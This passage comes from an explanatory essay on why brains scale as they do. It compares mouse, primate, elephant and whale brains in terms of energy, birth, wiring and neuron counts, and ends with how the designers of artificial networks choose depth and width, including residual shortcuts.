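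### Hours of feeding

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel asked how long a primate would have to eat each day to support both its body and its neurons. For 11 species, from the marmoset to the gorilla, they estimated the daily energy need from Kleiber's law and divided it by the hours that the species spends feeding. The energy gained per hour rose roughly as the square root of body mass, more slowly than the body's needs. With *N* billion neurons, the hours of feeding must satisfy

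hours × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

A person who weighs 70 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons needs 2,210 kilocalories a day, 1,694 for the body and 516 for the brain. An hour of feeding yields 237 kilocalories, so on a wild primate's raw diet this person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day, including 2.2 hours to feed the brain. Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and 10 at most.

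The formula implies a trade-off between neurons and body mass. A primate that feeds for 8 hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than 24 kilograms. A gorilla would need 122 billion more neurons, and another 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding a day, for its brain to make up 2 per cent of its body mass, as ours does. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel infer that great apes used their energy for large bodies, and that *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, could get enough energy for its brain only because it cooked. Cooked food is quicker to chew and yields more energy.

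The weak point is the paper's figure for energy gained per hour, which is calculated from what each species needs rather than measured. This treats an animal that stops eating when it has had enough as one that could not have eaten more. The paper does give some direct evidence that large apes are short of time. Gorillas that lose feeding time to heavy rain make it up by resting less, and orangutans lose weight when food is scarce.

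Diet also complicates the conclusion about cooking. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which are poor in energy. National Geographic points out that this alone might explain why their brains are not larger, and that meat and fat could have given our ancestors enough energy without cooking. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* reworks the calculation, assuming that the energy gained per hour does not depend on body mass, and rejects the conclusion. The result also depends on how much energy the brain is assumed to use. With Hofman's 15 watts in place of 516 kilocalories a day, the person in the example needs 8.5 hours of feeding instead of 9.3, not far above what gorillas manage. The trade-off between neurons and body mass is more robust than the claim about cooking, because on any given diet both have to share the energy from the same hours of feeding.

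### Birth

A human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. The traditional explanation, often called the obstetrical dilemma, is that walking on two legs favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains favoured a wide one, so babies had to be born early, before their brains had grown much. A newborn human's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in a chimpanzee. If this account is right, the mother's hips limit how large a brain can be at birth.

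Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the mother's energy supply determines the time of birth. People can sustain only about 2 to 2.5 times their resting energy use for months. A pregnant woman reaches about twice her resting rate near the end of pregnancy, when the fetus's needs are still rising, so birth comes when she can't supply much more. They pointed out that human pregnancy is slightly long for a primate of our size, not short. They also cited evidence that women walk as efficiently as men despite having wider hips, which removes the supposed reason for keeping the pelvis narrow.

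The pelvic account predicts that if women had wider hips, pregnancy could last longer and babies could have larger brains. The metabolic account predicts little change, but nobody can run the experiment. The metabolic account explains the timing of birth well, but it does not explain why the baby fits so tightly through the pelvis. If a wider pelvis made no difference to walking, selection should have widened it, because obstructed births kill mothers and babies. Both limits may therefore apply, with the mother's metabolism determining when birth happens and her narrow pelvis making birth dangerous.

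Other evidence makes the mother's energy the more likely limit on brain size in general. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds good support among large-brained apes and humans for Robert Martin's maternal energy hypothesis, that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's life. The extra demand starts well before birth. Hofman reports that a human fetus's brain is already twice the size of a chimpanzee fetus's at 16 weeks, and that from 22 weeks its growth continues to accelerate while the chimpanzee's slows. He doubts that the pelvis limits adult brain size, and most of the human brain's growth takes place after birth.

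### Growing up slowly

The mother's pelvis does not limit brain growth after birth, but that growth leaves a child with a small body and a brain that needs a lot of energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* combined two kinds of brain scan to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At birth, this is equivalent to 52.5 per cent of the body's resting energy use in boys and 59.8 per cent in girls, and the share peaks in childhood at about 66 per cent. This may explain why children grow so slowly for so long, since energy that the brain uses cannot build muscle and bone. The timing fits this explanation, but a match within one species cannot show which caused the other.

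Slow growth delays breeding, and some animals die during the delay. Suppose a larger brain delays the first offspring by five years. If 5 per cent of the young die each year, 77 per cent (0.95⁵) survive the delay, and each survivor has to leave about 1.3 times as many offspring (1 ÷ 0.77) to make up for those that died. If 20 per cent die each year, only about a third survive, and the larger brain has to triple the number of offspring per survivor to break even. For a mouse, which rarely lives more than a year or two in the wild, no plausible gain in intelligence would make up for a five-year delay.

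Learning makes the problem worse, because a large brain burdens the animal from the start but helps only after the animal has learned something useful. This disadvantage is smaller in a species whose members already live long and protect their young. Luppi and colleagues describe how parents and the wider group keep human children alive through many years of helplessness, which also give the children time to learn from adults. A larger brain may also reduce the risk of death, as it did for female guppies in streams with a predator. Large brains are therefore most likely to be a net benefit in animals that already have several other features, which may be why so few lineages evolved them.

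Late breeding also slows evolution. A century spans about 400 generations of mice but only four of humans, so the species with the largest brains are among the slowest to evolve larger ones.

### Wiring

The cell bodies and synapses of the cortex lie in its grey matter. The white matter underneath consists mainly of long axons that connect distant parts of the cortex. It takes its colour from myelin, a fatty insulation around many axons that speeds up their signals. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that across mammals white matter volume rises as about the 1.23 power of grey matter volume.

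They derived the exponent from geometry, assuming that every square millimetre of cortex sends the same cross-section of axons into the white matter, whatever the size of the brain. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the area of the cortex multiplied by the average axon length, which grows as the cube root of volume, or the ⅓ power. If the cortex kept the same thickness, its area would grow in proportion to its volume, and white matter would grow as the 1 + ⅓ = 1.33 power of grey matter. Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, so the area grows only as about the 0.9 power of grey matter, which gives white matter an exponent of 0.9 + 0.33 = 1.23.

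When grey matter increases a thousandfold, white matter increases by a factor of 1,000^1.23, or about 4,900. One hemisphere of a mouse's cortex has about 107 cubic millimetres of grey matter and 8.8 of white, a ratio of 12 to 1. After the increase it would have 107 cubic centimetres of grey matter and 43 of white, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The extra wiring uses energy and has to fit inside the skull.

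Small differences in the exponent matter over such a range. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found 1.28 for the neocortex in 45 species, which would give a 6,900-fold increase in white matter. The more serious dispute is whether one rule covers all mammals. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, measured similar exponents in rodents (1.25) and primates (1.18), but the two groups follow separate curves, and a primate has more white matter than a rodent with the same volume of grey matter. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* also found no universal rule. A human has roughly 3,000 times as much cortical grey matter as a mouse. By Zhang and Sejnowski's rule, a mouse's cortex scaled up that far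 would be only about a third white matter, but white matter makes up more than 40 per cent of the human neocortex. The separate curves may explain the difference.

The difference between rodents and primates is much larger when brain size is measured in neurons instead of volume. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found that white matter grows as about the square of the number of cortical neurons in rodents, but as only the 1.08 power in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore require about a hundred times as much white matter in a rodent but only twelve times as much in a primate, so how much wiring a larger brain needs depends heavily on the kind of brain selection starts from.

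### Delay and local connections

A brain with the same shape as another but a thousand times the volume is ten times as wide. If a thin axon without myelin carries signals at half a metre a second, a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross one centimetre and 200 milliseconds to cross ten. A delay of 200 milliseconds is long for an animal that has to combine sight and sound in time to escape a predator.

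Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take more energy and space. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Without myelin, speed rises as the square root of width, so an axon would have to be a hundred times as wide to carry signals ten times as fast. Myelin makes speed rise in direct proportion to width, but an axon ten times as long must still be ten times as wide to keep the delay constant, which gives it a thousand times the volume.

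Only a few connections thicken substantially as brains get larger. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, reports that the average width of long axons increases only weakly with brain size, and that the thickest 5 per cent account for most of the increase. The fastest axons cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but many others are much slower.

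Packing smaller neurons more closely would shorten the distances, but axons cannot shrink much further. An axon starts a signal when enough ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, open together. Heat also makes single channels open at random. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one such random opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the cortex are already close to this size.

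Larger brains also cannot keep every part connected to every other. Connecting each of *U* units to all the others takes U × (U − 1) fibres, so a thousandfold increase in units requires about a millionfold increase in fibres. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) calculates that the percentage of neurons each neuron connects to scales as the −⅓ power of grey-matter volume. A thousandfold increase in grey matter would therefore reduce that percentage to a tenth of its previous value. Signals can still get from one neuron to another in about two steps, because a few long connections link groups of neurons that connect mostly among themselves.

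Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, looked for this pattern in brain scans of 14 primate species spanning a 350-fold range in brain size. They divided each hemisphere into 50 patches and traced the fibres between them. Larger brains had a smaller share of the possible connections, and especially few long ones. Their neighbouring patches formed tighter clusters, and their left and right hemispheres differed more in their connections. The details are less certain than the trend, because several species were represented by a single preserved brain and the fibre paths were inferred from the movement of water.

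Some apparent signs of intelligence may therefore be consequences of size. Changizi told Scientific American that larger brains divide into more specialised areas because they cannot keep everything connected, and that this "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter". If he is right, the fact that humans have more cortical areas than mice is weaker evidence of a better design than it seems. Long connections do appear to be worthwhile, though. The same article describes studies in which people with more direct paths between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory, but these are correlations, and one study had only 29 subjects.

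Hofman argues that a brain eventually needs so much wiring that growing larger no longer helps. Extrapolating from monkeys and apes, he estimates that white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain, and that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. No primate has ever had a brain that large, and the calculation assumes that the brain's organisation would stay the same as it grew. Even if he is right, the limit is well above human size. Wiring makes each increase up to our size harder but doesn't prevent it, so the limit cannot explain why evolution took so long to get from small brains to ours.

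### Which costs a machine would avoid

The limits set by feeding, pregnancy and birth apply only to animals. A computer does not have to eat, fit through a pelvis or live on what another body can supply. It also does not have to survive predators before it can be copied, so a designer can spend years on a system that is useless until it is finished. Natural selection can favour such slow development only if enough of the animals that undergo it live to breed.

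Slow maturation belongs only partly in this group. An artificial network also has to learn before it is useful, and its training takes time and energy. But engineers can copy a trained network as many times as they like, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, describe Rolf Landauer's result that any physical system, however it is designed, must use energy to erase information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If each of the cortex's 80 trillion synapses passed on one bit a second, a brain running on 15 watts would use about 60 million times that minimum per bit. The energy a brain actually uses therefore depends far more on its materials and design than on this physical limit.

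The parts of any large system in three-dimensional space are far apart on average, so connecting them takes up volume and delays signals. Computers have the same problems, which appear as limits on power and communication, but on a different scale. Light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast as a signal in the fastest axons. Noise also affects computers, because very small transistors become unreliable for much the same reason as very thin axons.

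In these cases physics requires a trade-off, and biology determines how severe it is. Evolution has been limited to ion channels and membranes for more than half a billion years, but an engineer can choose a faster material. This is an example of premise 2, because no series of small, useful changes is likely to turn an axon into a glass fibre. But slow growth, early death and the need for food are the constraints that most plausibly kept small mammals' brains small. A designer would avoid these even if their design for an intelligent brain were no better than natural selection's.

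## What separates a mouse brain from a human brain

The last common ancestor of humans and mice was a small mammal that lived in the time of the dinosaurs. *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation* puts the split between the line that led to primates and the one that led to rodents and rabbits at about 80 million years ago. *Comparative genomics reveals putative evidence for high-elevation adaptation in the American pika*, which compared 4,777 gene families in nine species, puts it at about 88 million years ago.

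Both lineages have changed since then, so a difference between living mice and humans could have arisen in either one. To find out which, biologists look at a mammal whose ancestors branched off earlier, such as a cow. If the cow resembles the mouse, the change probably happened in our lineage. If it resembles us, the change probably happened in the mouse's lineage, and Kelava and colleagues suspect that this is how the mouse got its smooth cortex.

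Mouse and human brains have most of their parts in common. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, reports that primates have almost all the structures and cell types found in mice, and warns against calling any species "more evolved".

### The two brains in numbers

| | Mouse | Human | Human ÷ mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 0.45 g | 1,350–1,500 g | about 3,000 |
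| Share of body mass | about 2% | about 2% | about 1 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 75 million | 86 billion | about 1,150 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 14 million | 16 billion | about 1,140 |
| Cortical areas | about 42 | more than 180 | about 4 |
| Synapses per cortical neuron | about 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 1 |

The last row is the least certain. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the mouse cortex 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, or roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. The human figure comes from a 2003 estimate by Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues of 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex, divided among about 21 billion neurons. If the cortex has only 16 billion neurons, the average rises to more than 9,000 synapses per neuron. Other methods give quite different totals for both species, so these figures aren't evidence that either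 species has more synapses per neuron.

The equal shares of body mass are misleading, because small mammals generally have large brains for their size. The psychologist Harry Jerison corrected for this with the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a typical mammal of the same body mass M. He calculated the expected brain mass as 0.12 × M^(2/3), with both masses in grams. This gives about 1 gram for a 25-gram mouse, whose brain weighs less than half that, and about 200 grams for a 70-kilogram human, whose brain weighs seven times as much.

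The encephalization quotient puts humans first among mammals, but it ranks other species inaccurately. Capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, gives two reasons to abandon the quotient. First, brain mass rises with body mass at different rates in different groups of mammals, so no species has a single "expected" brain mass. Second, mammalian brains differ in organization as well as size, so a gram of brain does not necessarily contribute as much to cognition in a carnivore as in a monkey.

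### Why an enlarged mouse brain would not be a human one

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used her counts of neurons to work out how brain mass M rises with the number of neurons N:

- rodents: M ∝ N^1.55
- primates: M ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore 35 times as heavy (10^1.55), whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. The density of the other cells hardly changes, so she infers that neurons, counting all their branches, are larger in larger rodent brains. In primates they stay about the same size.

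By the rodent rule, a brain with our 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms, about four times as much as the heaviest known animal brain. Azevedo (2009) extended the rule to body weight and calculated that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would weigh 109 tons. A rodent brain the size of ours would have only 12 billion neurons, about 2 billion of them in the cortex. A baboon's brain has more cortical neurons than that and weighs 152 grams.

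These are long extrapolations. The largest rodent, the capybara, has a 75-gram brain, so 1.5 kilograms is 20 times the largest rodent brain and 35 kilograms is nearly 500 times. The 35-kilogram figure also depends heavily on the exponent. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, fitted one rule to many kinds of non-primate mammal and got an exponent of 1.29, which would put a brain with 86 billion neurons at only 6 to 8 kilograms.

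The result for the cortex is more reliable. The same pooled data give a cortical exponent of 1.58, which implies that a non-primate cortex with our 16 billion neurons would weigh about 20 kilograms. The exponent for rodents alone, 1.74, gives about 40 kilograms. The human cortex weighs 1.2 kilograms. The ten extra doublings of progenitor cells described earlier would therefore give a mouse as many cortical neurons as a human, but the cortex would probably be too heavy for any animal to carry.

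Direct comparisons of living species show that a primate can have far more neurons than a rodent with a brain of similar size. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams, less than that of a capybara, a large rodent, but has 3.7 billion neurons to the capybara's 1.6 billion, and nearly four times as many in the cortex. Owl monkeys and agoutis, which are also rodents, have brains of similar size, but the monkey has 442 million cortical neurons and the agouti has 113 million.

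In hoofed mammals, carnivores, marsupials and elephants, neurons thin out as the cortex grows, much as they do in rodents, so primates seem to be the ones that changed. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, primates avoided this thinning rather than starting to pack neurons more tightly. The magazine Sapiens reports that Herculano-Houzel's work dates the change to more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates separated from rodents.

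This complicates the claim that evolution only had to enlarge a small brain. At some point evolution also changed how brains scale, so every later increase in the number of neurons in our lineage needed far less tissue. Nobody knows how many mutations that change took. If it took only a few, selection could have made it quickly, and the rarity of primate-like brains would be partly luck.

### A scaled-up primate brain

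Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain follows the primate rule and is exceptional only in its size. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and humans have 86 billion. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the human brain's mass, compared with 42 per cent in the mouse, but it holds only 19 per cent of our neurons, well within the 13 to 28 per cent found in most of the mammals she counted. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that our ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the brain's deeper structures is also normal for a primate, and that some other primates have a higher ratio.

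If the great apes are left out of the comparison, the human brain differs by only 10 per cent from the mass expected for a primate of our body size. Herculano-Houzel concludes that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies for their brains, which agrees with her account of how primates divide their energy between brain and body.

The rule fits the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most, less closely than it sounds. It predicts 25 billion neurons in the human cortex, over 50% more than the actual 16 billion. That gap looks small on a graph that covers a several-hundredfold range of brain sizes. Cell counts also don't measure changes in wiring, so a brain could fit all of these rules and still work differently.

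The rules also apply only to comparisons between species. Herculano-Houzel found in preliminary work that, among rats of the same age, those with larger brains did not have more neurons. If the same is true of mice, breeding them for heavier brains might mostly produce larger cells, although guppies bred for larger brains did gain neurons.

A human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon. She suggests that the step from gorilla to human could matter much more than the step from baboon to gorilla, because neurons work in combination and some abilities may appear only above a threshold. This is possible, but it makes her view hard to test, because almost any pattern of abilities will fit if tripling the neurons can have either a small effect or an enormous one.

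### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, so they are an obvious test of whether neuron number predicts intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted its neurons. It had 257 billion, three times as many as a human brain. However, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, despite having more than twice the mass of ours.

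Before this count, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had proposed that intelligence goes with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. An elephant has about 256 billion by that measure and a human 85 billion, so the proposal fails unless elephants are far more intelligent than humans. The researchers concluded that intelligence goes with the number of neurons in the cortex alone, and that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons probably control its trunk or process very low-pitched calls. A special function is plausible, because the elephant has 45 neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. But the researchers chose the cortical measure partly because of the elephant count, so the elephant can't also count as a successful prediction of that measure.

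Whales offer a new test case, but researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons they have. Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated in 2007 that a minke whale has 12.8 billion, and a later study estimated that a pilot whale has more than 37 billion, over twice as many as a human. Both teams used stereology, in which a researcher counts cells in small sample areas of thin slices and scales up. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead divided the cortex of half a minke whale's brain into 148 blocks, dissolved each one and counted the nuclei. They doubled the result to include the other half and got 3.2 billion neurons.

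They think the earlier team sampled too little. It used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one for each sample area. The two methods roughly agree on the number of glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Glia greatly outnumber neurons in a whale's cortex, so they are harder to miss.

This is a strong criticism of the old number, but it does not fully establish the new one. The new count comes from a single whale, and part of the case for it is that it matches the rule for other mammals, although the dispute is about whether whales follow that rule. Some other mammals do not. A raccoon has twice as many cortical neurons as the rule predicts, and a brown bear has about a quarter of the predicted number. An older direct count in a fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, nearly three times the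 minke's density. At 7,000 per milligram, the minke's cortex would have about 8 billion neurons, which is still only half as many as ours. Humans would therefore have more cortical neurons than this whale even if the new count were far too low.

| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 16 billion |
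| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

The number of cortical neurons is clearly a better guide to intelligence than brain mass, which would rank a giraffe above a chimpanzee. Ranking animals by this number puts humans first and elephants close to chimpanzees, which fits their known behaviour. It also implies that a giraffe is about as capable as a macaque and a minke whale about as capable as a baboon, but that part of the ranking is a guess because nobody can give a whale and a baboon the same tests.

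Even correct neuron counts are a fair way to compare brains only if one neuron contributes as much as another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than a giraffe's, with fewer places for synapses. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about a third in its relatives on land, so some of the whale's neurons may work partly to produce heat.

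### Cell types, wiring and areas

Individual neurons also differ between humans and mice. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019) measured which genes were active in nearly 16,000 cell nuclei from one area of the human temporal lobe, mostly from donors who had died. They then used a program to group similar nuclei, which gave 75 cell types, of which 24 were excitatory neurons, 45 were inhibitory neurons and 6 were non-neuronal cells.

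Hodge and colleagues then used the same approach to match the human cells to cells from two areas of the mouse cortex. Every major class had a counterpart. At a finer level, they could align 32 groups of neurons between the species, but only seven types of cell matched one to one. Layers 2 and 3 are much thicker in humans, but they found three types of excitatory neuron there, the same number as in the mouse. One of the human types varied a great deal internally, so evolution may have diversified an existing type without producing a clearly separate new one.

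The proportions had changed more. Inhibitory neurons come mainly from two places in the embryo. In the mouse, one supplies 68 per cent and the other 31 per cent, while in the corresponding human area the shares are 50 and 44 per cent. The pattern of activity of some familiar genes had also changed. A serotonin receptor that biologists use to identify one class of inhibitory neuron in mice was not active in the human version of that class, which matters for testing psychiatric drugs on mice.

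Later atlases cover the whole brain. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells into about 3,300 fine clusters, and Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted mouse brain cells into about 5,300. The higher mouse total does not show that mice have more types of brain cell, because the totals depend on how many cells a team samples and how different two cells must be to count as separate types.

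The connections between cells also differ. A milligram of grey matter contains up to 122,000 neurons in the mouse and about 21,000 in the human, so each human neuron has nearly six times as much tissue around it, including its own longer branches. In 2022, Sahil Loomba and colleagues used electron microscopes to trace the wiring in small pieces of mouse, macaque and human cortex. Inhibitory neurons were about 2.5 times as common in the human samples as in the mouse samples. Excitatory neurons did not receive correspondingly more inhibition, because many of the added cells connected to other inhibitory neurons. Nobody has shown what this expanded network does.

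Anatomists have long disputed whether the most important areas of the cortex are disproportionately large in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats Korbinian Brodmann's century-old figures, in which the prefrontal cortex takes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and about 10 per cent in small primates. Herculano-Houzel argues that modern measurements have refuted the idea of a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex, though she accepts that some parts of it may have gained neurons. The estimates depend heavily on where each anatomist draws the boundary. The rise in Brodmann's figures from small primates to humans could also be a consequence of brain size, because areas need not all grow at the same rate.

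Human brains also take far longer to mature. A mouse is adult within a few months, but Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues found in 2011 that the human prefrontal cortex keeps removing surplus synapses into a person's twenties. This gives experience many more years to shape the connections. Slow maturation may not be a separate adaptation, though, since Herculano-Houzel argued in 2019 that the age of sexual maturity rises with the number of cortical neurons across species, and that humans fit this pattern.

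### Mice with human glia

In one experiment, human glia functioned in the brains of mice that had received no human neurons. Humans have about as many glia as neurons, 85 billion to 86 billion by Azevedo's counts, rather than the ten times as many that textbooks long claimed. Since this is not an unusual number of glia, any contribution they make to human intelligence probably comes from what they do.

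Astrocytes are star-shaped glia that supply neurons and influence their synapses. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) injected the human cells that give rise to glia into the forebrains of newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. According to *Human astrocytes*, the cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus, matured into astrocytes as large, intricate and fast-signalling as those in a human brain, and joined the mouse's own astrocyte network.

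In adult mice with transplanted human glia, synapses strengthened more readily after repeated signals, and the mice did better than ordinary mice on several tests of learning, including fear conditioning. Han and colleagues also transplanted mouse glia into other mice and saw no improvement, so the benefit came from something about the human cells and not from the surgery or the extra tissue.

Transplanting human glia into mice has given the most direct evidence that human brain tissue differs from a mouse's in quality as well as quantity. The mice learned mouse tasks faster but gained no new ability, much like the guppies bred for larger brains. Better scores after such a transplant can also mislead, because they don't show that the same change would improve a human brain. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the transplanted glia carried a mutation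 that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease in people, yet the mutation was associated with better spatial learning in the mice. The paper also warns that transplanting human glia is a very complex model.

### Language and accumulated culture

Some of the difference between what mice and humans can do may come from outside the individual brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their abilities to knowledge built up by earlier generations. No single person could invent a kayak or a way to detoxify a poisonous root, and explorers who lacked such knowledge have starved in places where local people lived well.

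Almost everything that separates a modern city from a band of foragers arose without the human brain getting any larger. People had brains of about modern size 300,000 years ago, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago.

A simple model shows how strongly accumulated knowledge depends on copying. Suppose that each generation keeps a share *r* of what its parents knew and discovers an amount *d* for itself. Knowledge K then changes as

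K(next) = r × K + d

and settles at K = d ÷ (1 − r). If half is kept, knowledge levels off at twice what one generation can discover alone. If 90 per cent is kept, it reaches ten times that amount, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A species that learned from others slightly better than its relatives could thus end up with vastly more knowledge, even if its members were no better at finding things out. Language would raise *r* because it lets people pass on what they cannot demonstrate.

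In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. This suggests that humans start with a particular talent for social learning, and that the broader gap in intelligence develops as they use it. However, the testers were human, so only the apes had to deal with another species, which may have exaggerated the social difference.

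Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because an animal needs a suitable brain to acquire it. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home around 1950, and she learned to say only about four words, partly because apes control their voices poorly. Other apes have since learned more than a hundred signs, but none has come close to a child's use of language. A mouse raised in a human home learns nothing from the books and conversation around it. Henrich's argument is therefore strongest for the difference between apes and modern humans, where a limited change in the brain could have allowed a very large change in behaviour.

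### How much of the difference is scale

The number of cortical neurons doubles about ten times between a mouse and a human. About 8.9 of those doublings separate the mouse from the chimpanzee, and only 1.3 separate the chimpanzee from us. Ability doesn't simply follow the number of doublings. Chimpanzees are most of the way from a mouse to a human in many respects, since they make tools, form alliances and match small children at reasoning about objects, but they clearly aren't in language and technology.

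Scale is probably the largest difference between a mouse's brain and an ape's. Their cells are mostly of the same kinds, their circuits are similar, and primate species with larger brains generally do better on cognitive tests. The relevant measure of scale is the number of cortical neurons. Evolution could fit a large number of them into a brain of manageable weight only because cortical growth had changed in early primates. Differences in inhibitory neurons, wiring and glia may also matter. Researchers have shown that these differences exist, but so far they have measured how much they matter only for glia, where the effect on mice was modest.

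Humans have 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as apes, which seems too small an increase to explain the difference between them unless it crossed some threshold. Better social learning is a good candidate for what crossing it made possible, whether through the extra neurons themselves or a change in how they connect. No experiment separates these two possibilities, which have different implications for the evolutionary argument. If the extra neurons were enough, enlarging an ape-like brain would also have produced the capacity for culture. If the wiring had to change as well, someone who enlarged such a brain without knowing this would get a very capable ape that lacked that capacity.

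## What a designer of artificial networks can set directly

The designer of an artificial neural network decides how many layers it has (the depth), how many units each layer has (the width) and which units connect to which. The designer also chooses the training data and the objective, which is the score that training improves. Training then sets the parameters, most of which are the strengths of individual connections.

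An engineer can double a network's width without changing its depth, data or objective, whereas breeders who selected guppies for larger brains also got smaller guts. An engineer can also abandon a design and start again, and a failed version wastes money but does not end a lineage. The objective may be the biggest difference, because an engineer can train a network to predict text or win at chess, while natural selection favours only leaving more offspring.

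Some of these choices add many more parameters than others. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a layer of *w* units has about *w*² connection strengths, or parameters, and *L* layers have *L* × *w*². Four layers of 2,048 units have about 17 million parameters, while 32 layers of 256 units have about 2 million. Changing the width or number of layers usually means training the network again from the beginning, and the larger network may perform worse.

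### Why extra layers once made networks worse

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested "plain" networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. On a standard set of small photographs, a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a 34-layer network misclassified 28.5 per cent of images and an 18-layer network 27.9 per cent.

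The deeper networks also did worse on the training images, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The deeper networks also had enough capacity. An engineer could take the trained 20-layer network and add 36 layers that pass on their input unchanged, and the result would perform exactly as well as before. A 56-layer network as good as the 20-layer one was therefore possible, but training did not find one. Training for three times as long did not solve the problem. Like selection, training proceeds by small adjustments and can fail to reach a better state, though He and colleagues suspected that it was extremely slow here rather than stuck.

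They solved the problem with shortcut connections, which carry a signal past a few layers and add it to those layers' output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. When the best output is x itself, the layers only have to make F(x) zero, which is much easier to learn than how to reproduce x. The shortcuts add no parameters. With them, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 per cent, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. He and colleagues then trained a 152-layer network, and a combination of six networks of different depths won the 2015 ImageNet competition. They kept the same training method and redesigned the network so that the method worked.

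"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also describes a network with 1,202 layers, using shortcuts to make such depth trainable. The network made almost no errors on its training images, but misclassified 7.9 per cent of new ones, compared with 6.4 per cent for a 110-layer network. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, since the deeper network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 images to learn from, too few for the extra layers to help.

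### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

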